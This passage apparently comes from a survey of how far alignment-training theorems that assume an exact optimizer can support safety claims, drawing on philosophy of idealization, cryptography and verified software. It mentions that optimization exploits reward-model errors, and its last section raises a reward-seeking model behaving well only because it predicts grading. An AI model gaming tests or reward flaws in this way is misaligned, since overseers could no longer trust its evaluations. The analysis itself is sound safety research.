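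| 0.01% | Proportional to T | 0.00002 | 2.5 billion |
| 0 | √T | 0 | Never |

As p shrinks to zero, the average regret falls smoothly to its value in the last row, as the capsule's ratio does. The growth rate stays the same however small p gets and then jumps at zero, as the ellipsoid's ratio does. So the exact sampler is a good idealization for average regret but a bad one for the growth rate. A developer can treat an error rate of 0.1% as negligible here if they will stop the system after a million rounds, but not if they will run it indefinitely.

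The jump depends on how the specification measures error. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) limits two different divergences at once, for rewards that are linear in d features. Regret then grows no faster than d^(3/2)·√T, ignoring logarithms, which is the rate for exact sampling. This rate holds for any constant limit on the divergences, and only the constants in the regret bound get worse. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) adds that, in the worst case, regret can grow in proportion to T when only one direction of the KL divergence is small. This does not imply that approximate samplers fail on average.

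### Four claims behind one assumption

Theorists who assume an exact oracle know that nobody has one, so the assumption must serve some purpose other than describing a real one. In *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, Mäki (2019) lists four claims that an economist might be making by assuming that a country has no foreign trade. The list applies equally well to assuming an oracle.

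| Claim | Meaning for an oracle | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligibility | The real optimizer's error is too small to matter for the purpose | A measured error, and a bound on its effect |
| Applicability | The theorem covers only systems whose optimizer is good enough | A test that this system is one of them |
| Tractability | The proof would be too difficult otherwise | The state of the mathematics |
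| Early step | Later work will drop the assumption | A later theorem that does |

Only the claims of negligibility and applicability are about the real optimizer. Golowich and colleagues say they assume an oracle because theorists can't yet explain why supervised learning works so well. That is a tractability claim and a good reason to prove the theorem, but it doesn't show that any given network meets the specification.

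### Removing an idealization step by step

In 1985, the philosopher Ernan McMullin defended idealizations by arguing that scientists can remove them gradually. Luo and Chua retell his main example in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026). Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy and ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity. His version predicted finer details of hydrogen's spectrum and reduced to Bohr's model for slow electrons, so physicists could see that Bohr's main results had not depended on ignoring relativity. McMullin called such simplifications *Galilean*.

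By this standard, an oracle is justified if a theorist can replace it with something closer to real training and keep the conclusion. Some planning results meet the standard. When Singh and Yee replace exact values with values that are off by ε, the loss of the greedy policy rises in proportion to ε, so good estimates still give good plans. The imitation bound of Foster, Block and Misra does less well, because it is independent of the task's length only if the policy class contains the expert. Luo and Chua cite John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the idealization does. By that principle, the independence from length isn't genuine for a model that can't reproduce its expert.

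Critics object that nobody can remove every idealization, because nobody has a complete description of any real system. Luo and Chua reply that a comparison with a less idealized model is enough, and that it justifies the original within a limited range. Sommerfeld, for example, still treated the proton as having no internal structure. Similarly, a bound that includes ε supports conclusions about real optimizers over the range of ε and T where the bound is useful, even without a full theory of how networks learn.

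Removing one assumption can also affect the others. *Deidealization* (Knuuttila and Morgan, 2019) shows this with economic models, which omit some factors and hold others constant. Restoring an omitted factor can change the rest of the model. Many alignment theorems, for example, assume a fixed reward function. If the developer collects new comparisons during training and refits the reward model, the reward depends on the policy, and the optimum that the oracle was supposed to find keeps changing. A small error on the original problem then no longer shows that the policy is close to the current optimum.

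### When one condition already fails

A system that meets four of a theorem's five conditions isn't necessarily better than one that meets three. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this for economies in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). When an economy's best state requires several conditions to hold together and one of them can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy.

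A polluting monopoly illustrates the theorem. Suppose buyers will pay 10 − Q for the Qth unit of a product, and each unit costs 2 to make and causes 4 of pollution damage that nobody pays for. Society does best at 4 units, where the price buyers will pay equals the full cost of 6. A monopolist restricts output to raise the price, and here it also happens to choose 4 units. Competition, which would normally be an improvement, would raise output to 8 units in this market and reduce the net benefit to society from 8 to zero.

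Reward models can behave the same way. Suppose the reward model has two flaws when it scores the earlier harmful response, whose true reward is −1. It adds 2 for the response's flattering tone and subtracts 2 for its length, so the score is still −1. At β = 0.1, the exact KL-regularized optimum then gives this response about 5 times in a billion. If a developer fixes only the length flaw, the score rises to 1 and the optimum gives the harmful response 69% of the time. Improving the optimizer while the reward is wrong can be just as damaging, as the earlier comparison with best-of-N showed.

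The theorem of the second best means that a developer needs a separate argument that a given improvement helps, though it doesn't imply that improvements usually backfire. A bound that covers all the errors together can supply part of that argument. If the bound adds a term for the optimizer's error to a term for the limits of the policy class, reducing either term lowers the maximum loss it allows. The actual loss may still rise, but not above that maximum.

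### Idealizations that nobody plans to remove

Weisberg describes two kinds of idealization besides the Galilean one in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). *Minimalist* idealization keeps only the factors that produce the effect. *Multiple-models* idealization uses several models that contradict each other, each good at a different task. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg hold in *Idealization* (2014) that each kind has its own justification. Assuming an oracle may therefore be legitimate even if nobody can remove the assumption.

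The usual example of a minimalist idealization is the assumption that gas molecules never collide. They do collide, but at low pressure the collisions make no difference to the relation between pressure and volume, and leaving them out makes that clear. Li and Yan's counterexample to VPO works similarly. It gives the learner an exact optimizer, and the learner still gets stuck on bad responses, so the failure must come from how VPO chooses its comparisons. A realistic optimizer would have weakened the explanation, because its errors could also have caused the failure.

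This justification covers only conclusions that do not depend on the oracle, and how long VPO stays stuck does depend on it. The earlier figure was 240 million rounds because the exact optimum almost never produces the good response. An imprecise optimizer that left the good response with a 1% probability would include it in a comparison after about 50 rounds on average. The example therefore explains why passive exploration is risky but does not predict how long a real training run would be stuck.

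Combining results from multiple models is risky because their assumptions may conflict. If one theorem assumes that training reaches the KL-regularized optimum and another assumes that it stops early, a developer can't claim both guarantees for the same run.

Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, doubts that the harmless parts of a model can usually be separated from the rest. To explain how fluids flow, physicists use a model in which point particles hop between the nodes of a hexagonal grid. No real fluid contains such particles or such a grid, and the model has no single false part to correct. According to Rice, *universality* justifies the model: systems that differ greatly in their details show the same large-scale behavior, and physicists can demonstrate why most of the details are irrelevant. The derivation of DPO resembles the grid model in one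 respect: a theorist cannot drop the assumption of an exact optimum and keep the central equation, which holds only for that optimum.

Relying on universality requires showing that many different optimizers lead to the same behavior. Overoptimization is a candidate because it occurs under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N. This is suggestive, but alignment researchers have no counterpart to the mathematics physicists use to show that microscopic details don't matter.

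Rice thinks explanations of boiling and freezing need a system of infinitely many particles. Norton replies that they need only the properties that finite systems approach as they grow, and that the infinite system can behave absurdly, for instance by starting to move without a cause. For oracles, it is safer to follow Norton by treating the theorem as a statement about better and better real optimizers and checking each property separately.

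Angela Potochnik goes furthest in defending idealizations. In *Idealization and the Aim of Science* (2017), she holds that many are permanent, because scientists use them to bring out causal patterns and make little effort to remove them or control their influence. Catherine Elgin makes the related point in *True Enough* (2017) that a "felicitous falsehood" helps people understand something by displaying a feature it shares with the facts. The exact optimizer of a flawed reward is a good example. No training run reaches it, but it shows how a mistake in the reward turns into behavior more clearly than real runs do. Neither view supports trusting a number from an idealized model. Luo and Chua object to Potochnik that scientists do check whether their idealized models are reliable, even if they can't restore every detail.

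### Conditions that someone has to arrange

In *The Dappled World* (1999), Nancy Cartwright argues that scientific laws hold mainly in special arrangements, where stable components work together, shielded from interference. A formula for falling bodies works for a steel ball in a laboratory but is little help in predicting where a banknote will land in a windy square.

On this view, a theorem describes what happens once someone has met its conditions, and a developer should ask which conditions they can meet. Some are easy to meet. The bound for χPO assumes that the compared responses came from π_ref, which a developer can ensure by sampling them from π_ref. Others are hard to maintain, such as a fixed distribution of prompts once the public starts using the model. A developer also cannot make the true reward belong to the learner's class just by deciding that it should.

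In *The vanity of rigour in economics* (2009), Cartwright writes that economics has been unfairly criticized for using unrealistic assumptions, since they can help a model isolate one cause, as Galileo did when he rolled balls down smooth planes. She is concerned instead about the extra structure a model needs to yield any result. If the conclusion depends on that structure, we may not be able to infer from it what the cause does elsewhere.

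One way to find out is *robustness analysis*, which Rice traces to the biologist Richard Levins and which means deriving the same conclusion from models with different assumptions. The conclusion that active exploration is valuable in preference learning is robust in one respect, because RPO assumes that rewards are linear in known features and Li and Yan's method does not. However, both analyses assume a powerful optimizer. Agreement between models can't show whether a conclusion depends on an assumption they all share, so more theorems with exact oracles would not show that this conclusion holds without one.

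### Adequacy for a purpose

These justifications support different conclusions, so it is not very helpful to ask whether an oracle is "realistic" in general. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, develops the view that we should judge a model by its fitness for a particular purpose. In a recent example from climate science, described in *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), researchers gave some models in a large international comparison less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept them for some other variables.

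A theorem can likewise be adequate for choosing between two exploration bonuses but inadequate for bounding the rate of harmful answers. Choosing a bonus requires only a correct ranking, whereas the bound requires a correct number for the right quantity on the prompts that users will send. Papers seldom state which purposes their idealizations are good enough for, and theorists often can't know. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) describes a related difficulty in microbiome research, where the people who produce data often aren't the people who use it, and argues that this separation can make adequacy for a purpose a poor tool for evaluation. In alignment, the developer who relies on a theorem knows the purpose, and the theorist knows where the proof would fail, so neither can easily judge adequacy alone.

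### Guarantees relative to a model

Even a theorem with a perfectly realistic oracle rests on assumptions about the problem, and the no-free-lunch theorems show why. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of predicting each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting from past days. Each rule is right on all three days in one history, wrong on all three in another, and right once or twice in the other six. If all histories are equally likely, no rule is better than guessing.

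Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that standard learning methods can be justified, in reply to people who conclude that no learning method can. These methods take both data and a *model*, a class of candidate predictors that expresses what the user already believes. A standard method guarantees that, for any suitable model, it will probably find nearly the best predictor in the class, though it can't guarantee good predictions in every possible world. This is enough reason to prefer minimizing the error on past data to maximizing it.

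Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, defends such guarantees as advice on method. People never start from nothing, he argues, so the useful question is how to proceed from what they already accept. The theory answers it by linking means to ends. For yes/no predictions, the gap between the error on m examples and the true error is at most of order

√((D + log(1/δ))/m),

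where D measures how flexible the class is and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Ignoring constants, a class with D = 5 needs about 80,000 examples for a gap of 0.01 at δ = 5%, and a class with D = 5,000 needs about 50 million. Anyone who wants the guarantee from limited data therefore has a reason to choose a simpler class, whether or not the truth is simple. The advice is only as good as the class, because a simple class with no good predictor in it gives a reliable route to a bad result.

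The same defense works for alignment theorems. They show that one method explores better or handles missing data better than another, given the Bradley-Terry model, a policy class and an oracle. But Sterkenburg sets aside the problem of finding the predictor with the lowest error, so his argument doesn't establish that results assuming an oracle carry over to real training. He also acknowledges that practitioners choose network designs largely by trial and error and trust test results more than theorems.

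His 2026 sequel, also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, discusses bounds whose error term depends on which class contains the best predictor. Statisticians call them *oracle bounds* because nobody knows which class that is. The user therefore can't calculate such a bound's value, but the bound can still be a reason to prefer the method.

A guarantee that training error will probably be close to true error holds before anyone draws the data. Sterkenburg warns in both papers that it doesn't imply that a particular model with a low training error is probably good. Suppose a company works on 1,000 problems, its model class contains a good predictor for only 10 of them, and the guarantee fails on 5% of runs. About 10 good models will then show a low training error, but so may up to 50 of the 990 bad ones. As many as five out of six models that look good could be bad, even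 though the theorem is correct and each run had a 95% chance of a training error close to the true error.

### Tests for explaining, guiding and certifying

A theorem *explains* something about training if real systems show the pattern it predicts, for the reason it gives. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, complains that theorems about idealized limits rarely lead to observable predictions about real models. He asks researchers to derive a "signature" from each idea and design an experiment to look for it. For example, the theory of infinitely wide networks predicts that a wide network's early training will follow a linear approximation, and that the match will improve with width and fade as the network learns new features. Experiments have found the match early in training.

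Li and Yan's analysis of VPO can also be tested on a given system's training runs. Runs that miss the good response in their first comparisons should stay stuck, and more so as β falls, while runs that happen to see it early should not. If both groups did equally badly, the explanation would be wrong for that system, even if the proof is sound.

A theorem *guides* design if it gives a reason to try one method before another. The ranking must still hold when a real optimizer replaces the oracle. For example, with an exact optimizer, χPO's penalty makes the earlier harmful response far rarer than a KL penalty does. A developer can train one model with each penalty, using the same optimizer and data, and see whether the advantage remains. The theorem doesn't need to be numerically accurate for this, because the developer can choose based on the experiment's results. Advice that is hard to test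 needs stronger support.

To *certify* a system, a theorem has to pass all of these tests:

1. The developer has measured the real component's error on the inputs that the theorem specifies, and in the same units.
2. Every other assumption holds by construction or has its own evidence.
3. The complete bound, with its constants, is low enough at the system's actual size and running time.
4. The bounded quantity is the one that matters for safety, and a system that matched the comparison policy would be acceptable.
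5. A further argument leads from the probability of success over many training runs to the one model that the developer has trained.

None of the four methods in the earlier audit passes. For instance, nobody knows how far PPO is from the accuracy that RPO requires, and Li and Yan's bound is vacuous for any realistic number of responses.

The testing result of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua comes much closer. It needs no oracle, so the first test doesn't apply, and it gives explicit numbers. It also provides the argument needed for the fifth test, because a model that passes the testing procedure either meets nearly all of the requirements or passed by luck, which had at most a 5% chance of happening. Whether the result passes the second and fourth tests still depends on how the developer chose the requirements.

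## How proofs with idealized parts have fared in cryptography and software

Theorems about alignment training are too recent to have much of a track record. Cryptographers and software engineers have relied on proofs with idealized parts for more than thirty years, long enough for attackers and testers to learn where such proofs are misleading.

### Hash functions treated as random

A *hash function* such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string, in this case 256 bits. Anyone can compute it, yet its outputs look random, and many security schemes depend on this. In the early 1990s, cryptographers had no definition that captured everything they expected from such a function. Bellare and Rogaway (1993), in *Random Oracles are Practical*, proposed a way around the gap:

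1. Define security in an imaginary world where everyone, including the attacker, can query a *random oracle*. It answers each new question with a random string and gives the same answer whenever anyone repeats the question.
2. Design a scheme for that world.
3. Prove that the scheme meets the definition.
4. Replace the oracle with a hash function.

The proof covers only an idealized setting in which the hash function is random. Bellare and Rogaway describe replacing that random function with a real hash function as "only a heuristic whose success we trust from experience". A real hash function can't be random, because it has a short description. The code for SHA-256 fits on a page or two, while a table of random 256-bit outputs for every 256-bit input would take about 3 × 10^79 bits to write down.

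This step let designers prove the security of schemes they already wanted to use. For example, a common way to sign a message is to hash it and apply a secret operation to the result. The usual properties of hash functions, such as the difficulty of finding two texts with the same hash, aren't enough to show that this is secure. Bellare and Rogaway proved that it is secure if the hash function is modeled as a random oracle.

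Bellare and Rogaway also gave conditions for replacing the random oracle with a hash function. The hash function must not have relevant structure that a random oracle lacks. MD5, a standard choice at the time, has such structure. Anyone who knows the MD5 hash and length of a secret text can compute the hash of certain longer texts that begin with it. The scheme must also be independent of the hash function, a requirement they left informal.

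### Schemes that no hash function can make secure

*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) constructs signature and encryption schemes that are provably secure with a random oracle but insecure no matter which hash function replaces it.

The construction adds an exception to an ordinary signature scheme. The signer reveals the secret key if the message is a program that correctly predicts the oracle's answer to that same message. A program can predict a random 256-bit answer only by luck, with a probability of about 10^(−77). But if a real hash function replaces the oracle, the attacker can submit that function's code and get the key. Picking the hash function at random after finishing the scheme doesn't help, because everyone who uses the scheme needs the code. Running the submitted program could take the signer too long, so the attacker also supplies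 a short proof of the program's output.

No sensible designer would include such an exception. Canetti and colleagues call their schemes "unnatural" and don't suggest that published schemes have the same flaw, but their technique works on practically any scheme. A proof with a random oracle therefore doesn't rule out structural flaws. Many cryptographers had believed that it did, and that only flaws in the particular hash function could remain.

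Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed so much about the implications that they printed separate conclusions. Canetti considered the model a bad abstraction. An ordinary security proof shows that anyone who breaks the scheme has also solved a well-studied hard problem, but someone may break a scheme proved secure in the model, once it uses a real hash function, without solving any such problem. Goldreich accepted the model only as a sanity check. He thought designers should drop a scheme that fails the check but not treat a pass as evidence of security. Halevi found the model a very useful engineering tool and preferred standards built on schemes with proofs in it to standards built on schemes without them. He considered whether the good record of these schemes so far was misleading, and thought this would become less likely the longer nobody published an attack.

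Seventeen years later, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) argued in *The random oracle model* that there was still no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a real weakness. They also gave examples of designers who avoided random oracles and ended up with weaknesses that the original protocols did not have.

### A proof system that accepts false statements

The *Fiat-Shamir transform* of 1986 relies heavily on this idealization. In many proof systems, a prover sends a first message and a verifier replies with a random challenge, which the prover must answer. If the prover's claim is false, it can answer only a few of the possible challenges. The transform removes the need for a verifier's reply by having the prover compute each challenge as the hash of the messages so far. If the hash is a random oracle, a cheating prover can do little except try different first messages until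 it gets a challenge it can answer. If one challenge in 2^100 is answerable, this takes about 10^30 attempts.

In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system rather than one designed to fail. The system is used for verifiable computation, in which a server proves that it ran a program correctly. In the attack, the program itself computes the hash function that generates the challenge, which lets the prover construct a false claim that always passes. The attack doesn't depend on a weakness in a particular hash function, so switching to another that the program can also compute wouldn't stop it. A designer would have to restrict the programs that the system accepts or choose a hash function too complex for them to compute.

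Bellare and Rogaway had ruled out this kind of dependence on the hash function. They were thinking of problems and protocols that refer to the hash function, but here whoever supplies the program can create the dependence, even if the designer was careful.

Cryptographers disagreed about how much to worry. The Cryptography Engineering blog post *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) calls ideal models "bogus" and warns that they can create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure in practice. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but the situations still highly contrived, and he doesn't expect practical attacks. He also thinks the result rules out a general proof of security for the transform. The practical risk depends on who chooses the program, so a company that only proves statements about its own programs is much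 less exposed than a public service that accepts programs from strangers.

### Fetzer's objection to verified programs

Software engineers use *formal verification* to prove that a program meets a specification, usually with a computer checking every step. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that such a proof could never guarantee how a program performs. He reasoned that deduction can establish the properties of an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process. People's knowledge of physical processes comes only from experience, so it is never certain.

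*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) describes both the angry and the more careful replies to Fetzer. Bevier, Smith and Young answered that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description is too small to matter, and that rejecting the description would mean rejecting all of physical science. Dobson and Randell thought that verifiers had oversold their work, but that Fetzer had overlooked how a proof can be good evidence without being a guarantee, since it shows that certain kinds of error are impossible.

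Barwise accepted the limits that Fetzer described but pointed out that all applied mathematics has them. He was more worried about the environment than about the computer. Many faults arise because designers did not anticipate a situation or a user, and people are much harder to model than circuits.

A misquotation in the same article shows how easily a condition can be left out. Barwise quoted the computer scientist Tony Hoare as saying that all the consequences of running a program can be deduced from its text. A reader pointed out that the quotation omitted Hoare's words "in any given environment".

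Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He adds that testing also has limits. A driver can learn a lot about a car from a short drive, but a computer system can behave like a car that runs perfectly until exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

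### Bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reported 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They read the code and specifications, then ran the systems while duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and causing other faults that real systems have to tolerate.

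| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | |
| *Shim layer*, which connects verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A duplicated packet made Chapar show a client a reply without the request it answered |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues disabled its protection against repeated requests |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the prover crashed, an IronFleet tool reported that every program was correct |

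The result for the protocols is impressive because they are notoriously hard to implement, and Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on a bug search that included them. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs. However, the sample contained 555 bugs, so a perfect proof of the protocols would have prevented only about 2% of them, while 390 of the bugs were in storage and management tools. The counts for verified and unverified systems aren't directly comparable, because the unverified systems had many more features and users.

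All the bugs came from false assumptions, and most were in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts meet. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers communicated over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. One of Verdi's crashes happened in code that a tool generated from verified code. When a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the code ran out of a type of memory that the proof didn't model.

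Some of the tests they recommend are simple. One gives the verifier an incorrect program and checks that it reports an error. Another, *negative testing*, deliberately breaks the implementation and checks whether it still satisfies the specification. Their toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

An earlier study of compilers, which translate source code into machine code, had a similar result. Fonseca and colleagues report that it found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in the verified compiler CompCert. According to Paulson, the CompCert bugs were in its unverified parts.

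### The assumptions that seL4 publishes

seL4 is a verified operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers publish a list of what could still go wrong. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof takes for granted about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and hardware that works as described.

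The list also includes assumptions that users have to satisfy themselves. Some devices can write directly to memory and could overwrite the kernel, so anyone who builds a system with them must verify their drivers or leave them out. The developers also list an assumption they know to be false. Their proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model contains every channel through which information can travel, but the model omits timing. An attacker could therefore learn a secret from how long an operation takes, and the theorem would still be correct.

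A public list of assumptions also shows researchers which ones they could try to remove. Klein and colleagues (2009) had to assume that the compiler was correct in the original seL4 proof. On some processors, a tool now checks the compiled kernel, so users no longer need to trust the compiler. seL4's developers warn that not every property holds on every platform and configuration, and that users may expect behavior the proofs don't cover. They still test the kernel. Paulson reports that they check whether its interface does what they intended, which the proof can't establish if the specification is wrong.

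### How far the comparison reaches

In both cryptography and software, the proved part held up well, and the failures came from the assumptions around it. Alignment theorems are less likely to have a similar record because of how training differs from hash functions and kernels.

Halevi's argument from time depends on people attacking the same object for years. SHA-256 is the same function for everyone who uses it, so each failed attack is evidence of its security for all of them. Each training run, however, produces a new network, and how close it gets to the optimum depends on the reward, the data and the starting model. PPO's code can also stay fixed, but its success varied between environments in tests by Laidlaw and colleagues. Years of experience with PPO are therefore weaker evidence about the next model than years of failed attacks on SHA-256 are about the next signature that uses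 it.

Failures are also harder to recognize in training than in cryptography, where anyone can check a forged signature in a fraction of a second. Developers usually can't tell whether a policy is within ε of the best one, and they have no formal specification of what people intend. IronFleet is a much simpler system, yet its developers disagreed with Fonseca and colleagues about whether its specification should rule out processing a request twice.

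Proofs of verified software usually cover the core of a system and idealize the parts around it. seL4's proof assumes that roughly 1,500 lines of assembly and start-up code are correct, and experts can review those by hand. Many oracle-relative guarantees idealize the core instead. RPO's theorem covers how the algorithm chooses rewards and comparisons, but it assumes an ideal optimizer produces every policy. The unproved part then determines most of the system's behavior, and nobody can review a network's billions of parameters line by line.

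The condition that a scheme be independent of its hash function has a close parallel in alignment. A reward model's test accuracy is measured on responses chosen independently of its scores, but optimization favors responses that the model overrates, much as the cheating prover exploits a known hash function. This weakens the objection that a counterexample is contrived. The bad reward models that Fluri and colleagues construct may be rare, but if training produces one, ordinary optimization will exploit its errors without a human attacker.

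Goldreich's sanity check is also less reliable for alignment methods. In cryptography, an attack that treats the random oracle as a black box normally works with any real hash function too, so failing the check is a good reason to drop a scheme. But an alignment method can fail with an exact optimizer and be fairly safe with a weak one, as best-of-10 was in the example with the overrated harmful response. A method that fails with an exact optimizer might therefore become unsafe as optimization improves, but the failure doesn't show how today's version behaves.

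The testing habits of cryptography and software carry over to alignment better than their track record does. Højmark and colleagues already used a form of negative testing when they tried their method on models trained to please a known target, which let them notice when the method gave a wrong answer.

Developers could also publish a list of the assumptions behind their guarantees, as the seL4 project does. For a model trained with DPO, the list would include whether the compared responses came from the reference policy and how the developer decided when to stop training. It would also include the assumption that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, even where the developer knows that people's choices don't fit it. Each new training run would need its own list.

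## Weighing the guarantee in a safety case

A list of assumptions shows where a guarantee might fail. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system also needs to know how likely that failure is and how much harm it would cause. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies set this out in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The argument breaks a top-level claim into smaller ones until each can be supported by a test result, a calculation or a record of how engineers built the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that safety cases were formally introduced in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. A theorem about training can be part of the evidence, as in the safety case researchers have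 sketched for training by debate.

### From a conditional theorem to a risk

An oracle-relative theorem can at best give the probability of failure on the condition that its assumptions hold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to remove such a condition. Let X be the failure, and let A mean that every assumption holds and the proof is correct. Since A is either true or false,

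P(X) = P(X given A) · P(A) + P(X given not A) · P(not A).

Suppose a theorem shows that a model gives a seriously harmful answer at most once in a million uses. The theorem's assumptions have a 90% chance of all holding, and if they don't, the model gives such answers 1% of the time. The overall rate is 0.000001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the proved rate.

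| Change | Failure rate if A holds | P(A) | Failure rate if A is false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | 0.9 | 1% | 0.001001 |
| Theorem a thousand times stronger | 1 in a billion | 0.9 | 1% | 0.001000 |
| Better evidence for the assumptions | 1 in a million | 0.99 | 1% | 0.000101 |
| A backup that still works if they fail | 1 in a million | 0.9 | 0.1% | 0.000101 |

Tightening the theorem's bound a thousandfold lowers the risk by less than 0.1%. Raising P(A), the probability that the assumptions hold, to 0.99 cuts the risk about tenfold. A backup that catches 90% of the harmful answers produced when the assumptions fail has about the same effect.

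Under this formula, if A includes an exact optimizer and the developer knows that training is inexact, P(A) is zero and the theorem has no effect on the estimate. A theorem that tolerates an error of ε is more useful, because A then only requires the error to be below ε, which it may well be. Ord and colleagues make a similar allowance when they ask whether a scientific theory is *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for the question, rather than correct.

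The total is also an average over two very different situations, because an assumption that is false is usually false for every use of the model. Over a million uses, the developer in this example has a 90% chance of a system that gives about one harmful answer and a 10% chance of one that gives about 10,000, so the average of 1,001 is far from either outcome.

### Where the probabilities could come from

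A proof doesn't contain an estimate of P(A), the probability that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues use retractions to estimate roughly how often scientific arguments are flawed. In a large biomedical database, journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, and a statistical model put the rate between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. Retraction rates are of little help with an alignment theorem, though, because a computer can check the proof, which removes most of the risk of a mathematical mistake, and nobody retracts a correct proof just because real systems don't meet its conditions.

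A developer can check the optimizer's record on tasks with known solutions, such as the small environments in which Laidlaw and colleagues tested PPO, but this is weak evidence of how it will perform on a language model. Some assumptions have no such record. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider it inevitable that expert judgment will remain important, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through a fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. They suspect that high confidence will be very hard to reach even for the lowest-level claims, particularly those about future outcomes.

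A safety analysis for the RHIC, an American particle collider, shows how experts can misjudge an argument. It put the risk of creating a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed, which is more than a million times the stated risk. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a real flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it hadn't survived. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion, so the conclusion that the collider was safe still held.

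The failure rate when A is false is therefore not 100%, and it is usually the hardest number to estimate. Very small figures deserve suspicion for the same reason. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a physicist's spoken estimate that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider is less than 10^(−40), and objects that the chance of the estimate itself being wrong is much larger than that.

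A developer can use even rough guesses to decide where to work next. Suppose there is a 9% chance of a minor flaw that would raise the failure rate to 0.1%, and a 1% chance of a serious flaw that would raise it to 10%. The serious flaw is much less likely but accounts for 92% of the added risk.

### Several assumptions at once

If five independent assumptions each have a 95% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 77%. With the same 1% failure rate when at least one assumption doesn't hold, the risk rises to about 0.23%. For all five to have a 99% chance of holding together, each would need a 99.8% chance.

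If the assumptions are not independent, P(A) could be anywhere from 75%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if they always all fail together. A developer who can't judge the dependence can safely use 75%, which is not much lower than the figure for independence.

In alignment, a single cause could easily make several assumptions fail. A new group of users might change the distribution of prompts, ask for responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and take the reward model beyond its data. If each assumption's own probability is held fixed, this dependence raises P(A), the probability that they all hold. But it probably also raises the failure rate when A is false, because several protections disappear together.

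### When theory and testing count as separate evidence

Safety engineers often support one claim with two arguments, or *legs*, such as a proof and a set of tests. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compares this to running two versions of a program in the hope that one works when the other fails. If each leg has a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, both are flawed 1% of the time. But if a shared cause accounts for half of each leg's 10%, both are flawed a little over 5% of the time.

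Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, each designed to hold if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones. If they were stable and neutral, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

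A theorem about training and a test of the trained model are often not fully independent evidence. The developer may use the same reward model to train the system and to score the test, so a flaw in the reward model undermines both. A reward-seeking model may also behave well in the test because it predicts that its output will be graded. If the developer has already used the test to show that the optimizer's error is small, the test shouldn't count a second time.

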